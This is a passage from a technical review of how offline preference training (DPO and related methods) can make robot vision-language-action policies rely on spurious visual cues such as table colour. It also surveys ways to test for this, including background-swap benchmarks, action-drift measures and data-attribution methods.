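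Failed attempts also contain visual features that successful ones lack, such as a fallen tower. TPO lowers the combined probability of all the actions in the failed attempt, including sensible efforts to pick the blocks up again, so the policy could learn to avoid reaching for a block whenever one has fallen over. A failure that continues until the time limit makes this worse, because it adds more images of the fallen tower.

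In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues raised the trained policy's average success rate from 34.6 to 43.1 per cent by ranking attempts by their full score instead of pairing a random success with a random failure. They did not test whether the better pairs also made the policy rely less on incidental features.

### Reward models that follow the colour of the floor

No published robot experiment has deliberately tied the background to the preferred item in DPO training. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* comes closest, but it trained reward models. In its experiment, a simulated robot had to push a puck to a goal, either directly or past a wall. Good behaviour came from a scripted expert with a little noise added, and bad behaviour came from the same expert with ten times as much noise.

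In the direct task, all the good recordings had a blue floor and all the bad ones had a grey floor. In the wall task, the colours were reversed. After training, the researchers swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model still gave the better behaviour the higher score.

The baseline used the Bradley-Terry model, the standard preference model from which DPO is derived. It sets the probability of preferring the first trajectory over the second to $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their rewards. The table compares the baseline with the paper's own method, ReCouPLe, by accuracy in per cent after the swap.

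| Reward model | Direct push | Push past a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on one task | 23.3 | 11.3 |
| Bradley-Terry, trained on both tasks | 36.7 | 22.7 |
| ReCouPLe with equality constraint | 71.3 | 76.0 |
| ReCouPLe with inequality constraint | 79.3 | 90.0 |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the Bradley-Terry models were mostly relying on the floor, even though the behaviour itself differed a great deal. Training on both tasks helped only a little, although blue meant good in one and bad in the other. The model also receives a description of the task, so it can learn a separate meaning of blue for each.

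ReCouPLe adds a written reason to each preference, such as "pushes puck closer to goal". A frozen language model converts the reason into a vector $\psi$. The method then splits the representation $\phi$ of a trajectory into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel.$$

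Training makes the first part account for the preference. The equality constraint pushes the remainder to contribute the same reward to both trajectories, so that it doesn't affect the comparison. The inequality constraint only pushes the remainder to matter less than the reason. The simulator generated the reasons from the components of the true reward, so they were probably more reliable than people's reasons would be.

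The results are relevant to DPO because DPO uses the same formula, with $\beta$ times the policy's log-ratio in place of the reward. A combination of image and action that helps a reward model predict the labels can therefore help a DPO policy predict them too.

The comparison between a reward model and a DPO policy does not hold for features that depend only on the image. A reward model can give a bonus to any trajectory with a blue floor, and that bonus is enough to produce the low scores in the table. In a DPO policy, the same bonus for every action cancels out and leaves the action probabilities unchanged. Even a robot trained to maximise the faulty reward could not earn the bonus by behaving differently, because it cannot change the colour of the floor. The accuracy of 23.3 per cent is therefore strong evidence that preference training can make a model rely on the background, but a poor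 estimate of how much the background would change a robot's movements.

The same paper's experiments with a larger and a smaller cube are closer to DPO in this respect. The robot chooses which cube to reach for, so the cube's colour is a feature of the action and does not cancel. During training, the larger cube in each task always had the same colour. When the researchers swapped the colours, the accuracy of Bradley-Terry models that received the sizes, colours and positions as numbers fell from 98 to 54 per cent for picking up a cube and from 100 to 87 per cent for pulling one. The accuracy of models that received camera images instead fell from 83 to 17 per cent for picking up and from 100 to 5 per cent for pulling.

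The larger drop with images fits the argument that a spurious feature gains influence when the causal feature is hard to measure. But the image experiments also used fewer preference pairs and longer recordings, so the type of input may not be the only cause. All of these tests were in simulation. The researchers did not train a policy directly on preferences and reasons, which they leave to future work.

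### How DPO changes vision in image-and-text models

Researchers have studied DPO's effect on vision more closely in image-and-text models than in VLAs. Some of their results suggest that DPO helps a model make better use of the relevant part of an image. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same 20,000 images and questions. With one of their vision encoders, DPO scored 4.2 points higher on questions about charts and text in images and 2.4 points higher on other questions that relied heavily on the image. The difference was much smaller on questions that depended mostly on knowledge.

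They then removed the vision encoders from the models and tested the encoders separately. In one case, a simple classifier trained on the DPO encoder's features was 1.83 points more accurate at recognising photographs than one trained on the supervised encoder's features. The DPO encoders were also better at identifying which object each part of an image belonged to.

To see why, the researchers mapped how strongly the training signal affected each part of an image. In one example, both answers mentioned a window's curtains, but one described them as floral and the other as white. The DPO signal was concentrated on the regions relevant to the question, while the signal from supervised training was more scattered. The researchers suggest that contrasting two answers directs training to the visual details that distinguish them. By the same reasoning, two plausible robot movements that differ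 in where they place a block should direct training to the block and its target.

This is evidence that DPO does not inherently make a model attend to the background. The evidence is limited because the supervised model saw only the preferred answers and so had less to learn from. The study also compares the two kinds of training only with each other, so it does not show whether DPO would make a model more robust to a new background than it was before.

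Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, argue that many preference pairs train vision only weakly. People or language models often produce such pairs by editing the text of an answer, without considering how much either version depends on the image. Let $\theta_v$ stand for the weights that mainly process vision, $I$ for the image, $x$ for the question, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ for the preferred and rejected answers. Apart from a scaling factor, the DPO update to these weights is

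$$\nabla_{\theta_v}\log\pi(y_w\mid I,x)-\nabla_{\theta_v}\log\pi(y_l\mid I,x).$$

The two gradients don't necessarily cancel when both answers depend on the image to a similar degree, because gradients of similar size can point in different directions. The argument that they largely cancel is partly heuristic and doesn't account for this. For example, the descriptions of floral and white curtains both depend on the image but require it to contain different things, and Song and colleagues found a strong, well-located signal for that pair. Cancellation is more likely when the two answers depend on the image in the same way and differ only in something else, such as wording.

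*P²-DPO* reports little visual benefit from ordinary DPO. It measured how much more attention a model gave to the region containing the answer than to the rest of the image. Training on pairs corrected by people raised this ratio only from 14.7 to 15.6. Among questions where attention was already well focused, accuracy changed from 66.3 to 65.7 per cent.

P²-DPO makes its pairs by changing the image. In some pairs, the model produces the preferred answer from an enlarged view of the relevant region and the rejected answer from an image with that region partly erased. It produces other pairs from clean and noisy images. The method raised the attention ratio to 18.7 and accuracy to 70.1 per cent. The pairs do not account for all of the improvement, because the method also adds a loss term that rewards the model for becoming more confident when the relevant region is visible. Without that term,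 its score on a test of whether objects are present in an image was 86.2, about the same as the 86.4 for ordinary DPO.

Feng and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used 200 samples to compare the model's internal representations of original images and versions with important content removed. The two sets of representations largely overlapped both before and after DPO, so training on preferred and rejected answers had not taught the model to separate informative images from uninformative ones.

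DPO can also change how much a model relies on images in general. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) describes a test in which an image and a text gave conflicting evidence. Before DPO, the model tended to follow whichever came last. After training on 1,834 preference pairs, it followed misleading images less often overall. But when the image came first, it favoured the text even more than before, so it had not simply become better at weighing the two.

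These results suggest that, for robots, the content of the pairs matters more than the use of DPO. The policy has to locate the block to distinguish two plausible grasps when only one reaches it, but not to reject a movement that noise has made absurd. No one has compared the two kinds of pairs on a VLA while changing the background.

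## What else could make a policy worse after offline preference training?

A policy can get worse after DPO without relying more on the background, because offline preference training has other faults, most of them better documented than the visual one. Such a fault could explain the stacking results only if it lowered success on grey but left it slightly higher on white.

General damage can look like a visual fault if the base policy favoured the right movement by a smaller margin on grey. In the earlier example, the base policy gives the right one of two movements a probability of 0.70 on white and 0.55 on grey. Training that lowers both by 0.10 leaves 0.60 and 0.45, so a robot that takes the more probable movement fails only on grey. Such damage could not raise success on white, so the small gains there would need another explanation.

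### What the reference policy leaves free

Developers use a reference policy to keep the trained policy close to what it already does well. In the reinforcement learning procedure that DPO replaces, the penalty for drifting is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid o,q)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid o,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o,q)},$$

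which covers every action the policy might take. The DPO loss contains the log-ratios of only the two recorded actions in each pair, so it ignores any shift of probability among the others. Neither formula covers images outside the training data. A policy trained only on white tables incurs no penalty for changing its behaviour on grey.

The constant $\beta$ does not cap the margin either. If a pair always carries the same label, the loss keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows. The size of the loss gradient with respect to $m$ is proportional to $1-\sigma(\beta m)$, which is 0.5 when training starts. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 10, this factor is still 0.27, although the preferred action has become 22,000 times more likely relative to the rejected one than it was at the start.

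The reference policy seems to help in scenes that the data covers. Xia and colleagues included demonstrations from the original scenes in their mixed training sets. In those scenes, the base policy's average success rate across three tasks was 39.3 per cent. The two cloning methods reduced it to 30.7 and 28.0 per cent, while DPO reduced it only to 33.3 per cent and TPO to 35.3 per cent. KTO left it unchanged. The researchers attribute the smaller losses to the reference policy.

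Of the rival explanations, unchecked drift on unfamiliar images best fits the stacking results, because it allows success to rise on the white table while behaviour on the grey one changes in any direction. It fits the study by Zhu and colleagues, whose policy had never seen the grey table, better than the one by Xia and colleagues, whose training data included recordings of it. But the GRPO policy in the later study had not seen the grey table either, and it kept its success there. A suitable test could also distinguish drift from cue reliance, because errors caused by drift need not favour the movement that went with the white table.

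### When the preferred action becomes less likely

DPO can widen the margin between the preferred and rejected actions while making the preferred action less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They trained small language models on a single question with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. Most of the notable gains in probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

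A language model computes all its token scores from one shared list of numbers $h$. The score of token $z$ is $W_z^\top h$, where $W_z$ is a list specific to that token. To widen the margin between the preferred and rejected tokens, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the preferred token's list minus the rejected one's. The score of every other token then changes in proportion to $W_z^\top(W_w-W_l)$, and a token whose list lies further in that direction gains more than the preferred one. The preferred token can therefore become less likely, which a small update would not cause if every answer had its own adjustable score.

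The same could happen with movements. In an invented example, a robot chooses among four sideways movements, whose tokens the model has arranged in order of distance. The preferred movement is 5 mm and the rejected one is 0 mm. Training raises a movement's score by 1 for every 5 mm of distance.

| Movement | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm (rejected) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 5 mm (preferred) | 0.60 | 0.41 |
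| 10 mm | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 15 mm | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The margin has grown from 0 to 1 and the loss has fallen, but a robot that samples from these probabilities now overshoots more than half the time. It is unknown whether OpenVLA arranges its action tokens this way.

Displacement tends to be worse when the two answers are alike. For answers of several tokens, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal states while it produces each answer, giving $H_w$ and $H_l$, and score the pair by

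$$\text{CHES} = H_w^\top H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

A high score means that the two answers in a pair are similar. In one experiment, preference training that was meant to make a model refuse unsafe requests instead cut its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and removing the high-scoring pairs prevented this drop. Robot pairs made by adding a little noise to an action may be especially prone to displacement, because both actions follow the same image and may share several tokens.

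The effect is common in language models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers as evidence that DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both answers towards zero, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found a marked fall on held-out test data as well as in training.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connect displacement to vision in *ACPO*. In image-and-text models, the preferred and rejected answers often share words that correctly name what is in the picture. Making the rejected answer less likely also makes those words less likely, and they argue that the model then falls back on common phrases instead of using the image. Their method reduces the penalty on the rejected answer once the margin between the two answers reaches a target. In tests on InternVL3 models, it stopped the decline in the preferred answers' rewards and generally beat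 other methods on hallucination benchmarks. These results support the argument but don't prove it, because the method also adjusts the target for answer length.

A robot's equivalent of a common phrase would be a movement that occurs often in the demonstrations regardless of where the blocks are. A policy that fell back on such movements would miss the blocks on both tables and depend less on the table's colour, so severe displacement fits the stacking results poorly. It could better explain why DPO lowered assembly success in Xia and colleagues' unchanged scene, but they did not publish the probabilities needed to settle this.

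### Artificial mistakes and wrong labels

Xia and colleagues blame DPO's weak results on artificial mistakes, which are rejected actions made by adding noise. These can be poor training examples if the noise is too small or too large. If it is small, the rejected action may work as well as the preferred one, so the policy learns a distinction with no practical value. If it is large, the rejected action may be one the robot would almost never take. If that action's probability is already 1 in 10,000, for example, lowering it further frees almost no probability for better actions, and most of the useful change comes from making the recorded action more likely, as in behaviour cloning.

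Either way, the policy learns little about its own errors, such as closing the gripper just beside a block. We would therefore expect small gains or general harm, but not a loss specifically on grey. That loss also appeared when Zhu and colleagues used real failures.

Real recordings can have wrong labels too. In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) fine-tune diffusion policies, which produce movements by gradually removing noise, on comparisons between whole attempts. They assume that each step of the preferred attempt is probably better than the corresponding step of the rejected one. This assumption fails when the robot fumbles early in the preferred attempt but recovers. They also consider human labelling errors, and designed a loss that performed well with 30 per cent of the labels corrupted.

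If those errors are random, 70 per cent of the pairs initially push the policy the right way and 30 per cent push it the wrong way. That leaves 40 per cent of the intended push, so learning slows on every table. For performance to drop only on grey tables, the errors would have to depend on the background, which would again be a correlation in the data.

### Tokens that ignore distance

The mismatch between tokens and movements that APO tries to fix also affects DPO. Suppose that bins are 0.16 mm wide and two policies each give the recorded movement a probability of 0.2. One policy gives the remaining 0.8 to the next bin, and the other gives it to a bin 120 places away. The first robot is at most 0.16 mm off, while the second usually misses by 19 mm. The recorded action has the same log-probability under both policies, so it contributes equally to their DPO losses.

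Training can therefore lower the loss without improving the movement, or be wasted on separating two movements that would look identical on any camera. This should reduce precision on both white and grey, and do the most harm in tasks such as fitting a part onto a peg.

KTO and APO change the objective in different ways. Both start from the log-ratio of a single action, $r = \log\left(\pi_\theta(a\mid o)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)\right)$. In the version that Xia and colleagues use, training maximises the average of

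$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(r-z_0) & \text{for a desirable action,}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0-r) & \text{for an undesirable action,}\end{cases}$$

where $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose this term so that training compares an action with everything the policy might do, instead of with one rejected action. As the policy drifts, $z_0$ rises, and a desirable action has to become correspondingly more likely to keep the same value.

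KTO pushes hardest on an example when $r$ equals $z_0$, and the push fades on both sides. When $r$ is 4 away from $z_0$, the push is about 7 per cent of its maximum. DPO instead pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly, which may include pairs with a wrong label. Xia and colleagues estimate $z_0$ by matching images with actions from other examples. This estimate comes from training images, so KTO does not control how the policy behaves on an unseen table.

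The KL term does not account for the distance between tokens. APO does so through its error-based weights, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$. Suppose a batch has four actions with errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 mm, and both weighting constants are 2. If the actions are desirable, the one with the 5 mm error gets a weight of 0.71 and the others get 0.22. If they are undesirable, the one with the 5 mm error gets 0.29 and the others get 0.78.

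KTO and APO did better on grey, but their objectives may not be the reason, because both methods also used labels from human takeovers instead of mistakes produced by noise. TPO used labels from the same takeovers and scored 10 points below KTO on white and 14 below on grey. This suggests a general weakness in how TPO used the labels, although differences of this size could be due to chance.

### Wider margins in flow-matching policies

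Policies that generate continuous movements by flow matching have no tokens, but DPO can mislead them in a similar way. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, studied this on a two-armed robot. Their version of DPO, called Flow-DPO, replaces the log-probability of an action with the model's prediction error $\ell$ for it. The reward for an action is

$$r(a) = \frac{\beta}{2}\left(\ell_{\text{ref}}(a)-\ell_\theta(a)\right),$$

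and the loss is $-\log\sigma(r(a_w)-r(a_l))$. A negative reward means that the trained policy reproduces the action less accurately than the reference policy does.

Suppose the policy's error starts at 0.1 for both the preferred and the rejected action, and training raises it to 0.5 for the preferred action and 2.0 for the rejected one. With the researchers' setting of $\beta = 3.5$, the rewards are −0.70 and −3.33, a margin of 2.63. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.07, although the policy has become worse at producing the preferred movement.

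To prevent this, Wu and colleagues add a proximal regulariser, a penalty that keeps each reward close to zero:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a\in\{a_w,a_l\}}\left[\log\sigma(r(a))+\log\sigma(-r(a))\right].$$

In the example, this penalty rises from 1.39 to 2.45, which more than cancels the fall in the DPO loss. The policy can still reach a moderate margin, but no longer by getting much worse at both actions.

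The researchers tested each part of the loss on a packing task, in which the robot inserts two cosmetic containers into a holder. They ran 100 attempts with the containers in familiar positions and 100 with them in regions absent from the original demonstrations. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, after one round of training.

| Training loss | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
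| DPO, regulariser and cloning | 94 | 91 |
| DPO and regulariser | 88 | 81 |
| Cloning only | 90 | 75 |
| DPO and cloning | 87 | 70 |
| DPO only | 13 | 5 |

Under plain DPO, the preferred action's reward fell to around −100 while its margin over the rejected action stayed positive. Adding the regulariser alone raised success from 13 to 88 per cent. The data made this a hard test for plain DPO, because the researchers entered the same action as both preferred and rejected for images from the demonstrations and the corrected attempts. The DPO gradient is zero on such pairs, so plain DPO learned only from images recorded during failures, whereas the regulariser also constrained the policy on the other images.

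Adding DPO to cloning lowered success by 3 points in familiar positions and 5 in new ones, differences that could easily arise by chance. The collapse therefore seems to happen only without cloning. Unlike the drop in success on grey, it also appeared in familiar conditions. New positions change where the arms have to go, so these results don't measure sensitivity to the background.

### States missing from the recordings

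Offline training gives a policy no practice at recovering from the new mistakes its changed behaviour causes. This can widen the gap in success between backgrounds even if the policy uses the background in the same way as before. Suppose a robot makes a first mistake in 20 per cent of attempts on white and 50 per cent on grey, where the blocks are harder to see. A base policy that recovers from 80 per cent of its mistakes succeeds in 96 per cent of attempts on white and 90 per cent on grey. If fine-tuning cuts its recovery rate to 20 per cent, success falls to 84 per cent on white and 60 per cent on grey. The drop is 18 points larger on grey, about what the stacking studies found, although the policy sees the blocks as well as before. But success also falls by 12 points on white, and neither study found such a drop.

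Liu and colleagues trained a simulated robot to put an object on a plate and found that PPO did better than both GRPO and DPO, with two random seeds per method. They suggest that GRPO did worse because each movement changes the scene, which makes its comparisons between attempts unstable.

Their appendix explains that the method they call DPO is TPO. It ranked whole attempts by a sparse reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the object and 1.0 for placing it. Without the finer scores that Zhang and colleagues used, two attempts that never grasp the object score the same, even if one comes much closer. The result is a reason for caution about offline training with coarse labels, but it does not show how well DPO would do with better ones.

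When Liu and colleagues tested policies in changed conditions, they compared PPO with behaviour cloning on 16,000 demonstrations and left out DPO. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, over three seeds. For the strong texture test, they overlaid a changing pattern on the object, the plate and the robot arm.

| Condition | Cloning | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1 | 93.8 |
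| Unseen table | 71.9 | 84.4 |
| Strong texture overlay | 55.7 | 63.0 |
| Unseen starting pose of the arm | 33.9 | 79.7 |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6 | 74.5 |

PPO succeeded more often than cloning in every test, but was about equally robust to visual changes. On an unseen table, success fell by 8 per cent of its original value with cloning and 10 per cent with PPO. With the strong texture, it fell by 29 per cent with cloning and 33 per cent with PPO. PPO had a large advantage when the arm started in an unusual pose or the object moved, where practice at recovering should help.

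If gaps in the recordings make policies worse, offline training should do worst when positions change unexpectedly. But in the stacking studies' separate peg test, DPO policies did slightly better than their base policies when the peg moved. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that online practice alone would not stop a policy from depending on the background. Both of their policies had trained on 16 different tables, and the researchers suspect that neither method added visual robustness beyond what that variety provided.

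A related problem arises when the preference pairs are off-policy, meaning that they come from a different model. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL, an image-and-text model, on pairs that other researchers had collected for the InternVL series. Standard DPO converged slowly, and adding a cloning term to the loss made progress uneven. Training was most stable, and reached the lowest final loss, when they first cloned the preferred answers and then used the result as the DPO reference model. They published only training curves for this comparison, and a lower DPO loss does not guarantee better answers.

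Preference pairs built from a model's own answers can still make it worse if they are chosen by outcome alone. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question from Qwen3-VL and built pairs in two ways. The model's average score on three benchmarks was 81.1 before this training. It fell to 75.8 with pairs chosen by outcome alone and rose to 82.7 with pairs chosen using a detailed checklist for each question.

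Zhu and colleagues' robot pairs resemble the outcome-based pairs because they were built from the base policy's own attempts, labelled only as successes or failures. Coarse labels could therefore have harmed the robot policy even though it learned from its own attempts. But Yu and colleagues saw the damage on ordinary test questions, whereas the robot policy improved in its ordinary scene.

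## How can one test whether a fine-tuned policy follows the wrong visual cue?

Several of these faults can lower success on a grey table, so a fall in success is not enough to identify the cause. To attribute the fall to a spurious cue, one would have to show that the background changes which movement the robot chooses, and that training on the preference pairs caused this.

### Changing one visual factor at a time

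The simplest test changes one thing in the scene, keeps everything else the same and counts successes. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies the LIBERO tasks in this way along seven dimensions: background, lighting, camera view, image noise, object layout, the robot's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. A background change gives the walls, floor or tabletop a new texture. According to the supplement to the paper's 2026 conference version, 1,076 of the benchmark's 10,030 test tasks change the background.

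The table gives success rates in per cent from the researchers' first round of tests. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT further trained with online reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Original scene | New background | New lighting | New camera view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 25.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 78.5 | 79.6 | 15.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 92.4 | 85.8 | 59.7 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 90.4 | 87.9 | 58.3 |

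The last two rows show a policy before (OpenVLA-OFT) and after (RIPT-VLA) reinforcement learning. RIPT-VLA's excess drop is (97.5 − 90.4) − (97.1 − 92.4) = 2.4 points on new backgrounds and −1.7 points under new lighting. On the finished benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT scored 93.3 per cent on the background tasks and RIPT-VLA 91.6. If each policy attempted each task once, the 95 per cent interval for this 1.7-point difference runs from about −0.5 to 3.9 points. Reinforcement learning therefore changed robustness to backgrounds very little here, if at all. None of the ten models tested was fine-tuned with DPO.

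OpenVLA lost 51 points on these new backgrounds, whereas Xia and colleagues' OpenVLA base policy lost only 4 when the stacking table turned grey. Sensitivity to the background depends heavily on the task and the change, so a published score cannot replace testing the base policy in the same scenes.

Newer policies still do worse with new camera views than with new backgrounds. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports that its policy, MCF-Proto, scored 93.3 per cent on new backgrounds and 98.3 per cent under new lighting, but 69.7 per cent with new camera views. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy called ABot-M0 scored 96.75 per cent on standard LIBERO and 80.03 per cent across all the altered tasks.

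A policy could score highly on a new background by replaying a memorised movement, without looking at the target. Fei and colleagues found signs of this. Extra objects on the table barely affected several of the models, but success fell sharply when the target was in a different place. A background test therefore needs a companion test in which the blocks move and the background stays the same.

A camera on the robot's wrist can also hide a policy's dependence on the background in the main camera's image, because the policy might still finish the task using the wrist view. When the researchers replaced the main image with a black frame and left the wrist camera working, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of attempts.

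The researchers removed tasks that most of their models could solve, so the benchmark's scores reflect harder changes than a random sample would contain. The scores also cover only single changes, so they miss the effects of combinations. In 2,000 attempts per condition with OpenVLA-OFT, pairs of changes lowered success by more than expected from their separate effects.

### Comparing actions on edited images

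A policy can depend on the background without failing. To detect this dependence, one can change only the background of an image and compare the policy's predictions for the original and edited versions. The blocks and the arm are in the same places in both, so any difference between the predictions must come from the edit.

D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, built a method on this idea called Counterfactual Nuisance Behaviour Cloning (CFNBC). They take moments from recorded demonstrations, render each one again with a different appearance and measure the action drift,

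$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert N\big(\pi(\tilde{o}_t)\big)-N\big(\pi(o_t)\big)\right\rVert,$$

where $o_t$ is the original image, $\tilde{o}_t$ is the edited one and $\pi(o)$ is the action that the policy predicts. The function $N$ rescales each dimension of the action by its usual variation in the demonstrations, so that millimetres and degrees count equally. If the policy moves 6 mm left on a white table and 2 mm left on a grey one, and sideways movements typically vary by 4 mm, that step contributes a drift of 1.

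The researchers used behaviour cloning to train one policy in simulation to pass a cube between two arms and another to stack cubes. They then tested both under 22 visual changes, with 100 attempts for each. The changes affected the table and background, the lighting, nearby objects or a cloth under the cube. They came in four levels of severity, and some combined several of these alterations. For passing, success fell from 96 per cent in the original scene to an average of 30 per cent under the changes. For stacking, it fell from 90 to 32 per cent.

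Drift predicted which changes would do the most harm, and measuring it required no attempts at the task. Its rank correlation with failure rate was 0.88 for passing and 0.95 for stacking. The ranking of changes by harm differed between the policies. Changes to the table and background cut success to 9 per cent for passing but only to 71 per cent for stacking, while extra objects reduced stacking success to zero.

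These correlations compare different visual changes for one policy at a time. A DPO study would have to use the measure differently, comparing two policies under the same change. DPO might raise drift simply by making the policy respond more strongly to everything in the image. One could check this by also measuring drift when the block is moved, which ought to change the action. If drift doubled for both edits, the policy would have become more responsive in general. If it doubled only for the background edit, DPO would have made the background more important relative to the block.

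Drift has other weaknesses, most of which D'urso and colleagues acknowledge. When two movements are equally good, a large drift may only mean that the policy switched from one to the other. Small drifts can add up over many steps, and a robot may recover from a large one. The edit must also leave the correct action unchanged, which is easy to ensure when changing the colour of a wall but harder when changing a cloth under the block.

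The main limitation of the stacking results is that drift measures the size of a change, not its cause. A policy will drift on grey if it treats white as a signal to move left, but also if it locates the blocks less accurately on grey.

### Tracing failures to training examples

Another approach is to find the demonstrations that caused the policy's mistake. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on a task with a known background cue, in which a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf. The robot could pull horizontally when the book stood alone, but had to pull vertically when another book lay on top, to keep the upper book from falling. In the 120 demonstrations the researchers recorded, the background was correlated with the type of pull.

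| Situation | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Book on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

Both pulls are equally common overall, but three-quarters of the demonstrations on the white background show a horizontal pull. The researchers used behaviour cloning to train a policy on about nine-tenths of the demonstrations, then tested it on the white background. It succeeded in 44 per cent of attempts and often pulled horizontally even though there was a book on top.

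CUPID estimates how much each demonstration contributed to such failures. The researchers first run the policy 25 times and give each run $\tau$ a return $R(\tau)$ of 1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action $a'$ that the robot took in response to an image $o'$, they then estimate how the action's log-probability would change if one training step $(o,a)$ had counted slightly more:

$$\Psi_a = -\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid o')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(o,a).$$

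Here $\ell$ is the cloning loss on that training step and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Giving the training step a little more weight would shift the policy's weights in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell$, and the product converts that shift into a change in the log-probability of $a'$. A demonstration's score is

$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(o',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(o,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\right],$$

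where $\xi$ is the demonstration and $T$ is the number of steps in a trajectory. Demonstrations that made the actions in failed runs more likely get low scores.

In the bookshelf task, the method singled out horizontal pulls on a white background. After the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the demonstrations and trained again, success rose from 11 of 25 attempts (44 per cent) to 21 of 25 (84 per cent). The 95 per cent interval for this 40-point gain runs from about 16 to 64 points.

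The CUPID paper compares its method with Demo-SCORE, an earlier method that trains a classifier to distinguish images of successful and failed attempts. Failures tended to happen when a book lay on top, so the classifier appears to have treated the stacked book as the cause. Removing demonstrations with a stacked book would have made the real problem worse, because those demonstrations show vertical pulls. Comparing images of a DPO policy's successes and failures risks the same error.

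Retraining gives stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the data and the behaviour changed with it. But the result does not isolate the effect of the background, because removing horizontal pulls also makes vertical pulls more common overall. That could help with stacked books even if the policy had ignored the colour of the wall. Keeping the two pulls equally common while balancing the backgrounds would separate these effects. CUPID ranks demonstrations but does not identify the feature that makes them harmful, so a person still has to notice that the worst ones share a white background. Scoring the demonstrations takes about as much compute as training the policy.

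Agia and colleagues derived the method for behaviour cloning. To apply it to DPO, one could replace $\ell$ with the loss on a preference pair and rank the pairs instead of the demonstrations. The estimate would probably be less reliable, because the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and developers usually stop DPO before then.

### Attention and gradient maps

Many papers support claims about which visual cues a policy relies on with a heat map laid over the camera image. These maps are easy to produce, but they are weaker evidence than the tests above.

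An attention map does not show what the robot would do if a patch of the image looked different. Later layers may discard the information from a patch with high attention, and a patch with little attention may still affect which movement the policy chooses. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that the patch OpenVLA attended to most lay on the robot or a relevant object 96 per cent of the time. Yet masking the background lowered average success for every model they tested, including OpenVLA. Some of that drop may have occurred because a masked background looks unlike anything in the training data.

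Attention maps can also fail to show a change in the policy. *STAR* (2026) describes a way to alter a VLA's internal state while it runs, which left the maps almost unchanged, including the share of attention on the target object. Similar maps before and after DPO would therefore not prove that the policy still uses the image in the same way.

A gradient map shows how strongly a tiny change to each pixel would affect the output. This is closer to a causal test, but the gradient may not predict how the network responds to a large change, such as turning a white table grey. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested a related shortcut that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing part of a model's internal state. The estimates closely matched the real effect in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, where they were especially poor in early layers.

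One can check a map by masking the regions it highlights and seeing whether the action changes. The check needs a control, because masking any part of an image can disturb a policy. In *See like a Robot* (2026), the policy receives the three-dimensional position of each pixel. Masking areas away from the target object and the robot left success at about 52 per cent, and masks of the same size over the object and the robot lowered it further. In *GRAF-VLA*, Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) also used masks of matching size to test maps that combine attention with gradients. These maps identified important regions much better than random selection did, but on LIBERO they beat a simple attention map only when more than half of the patches remained visible.

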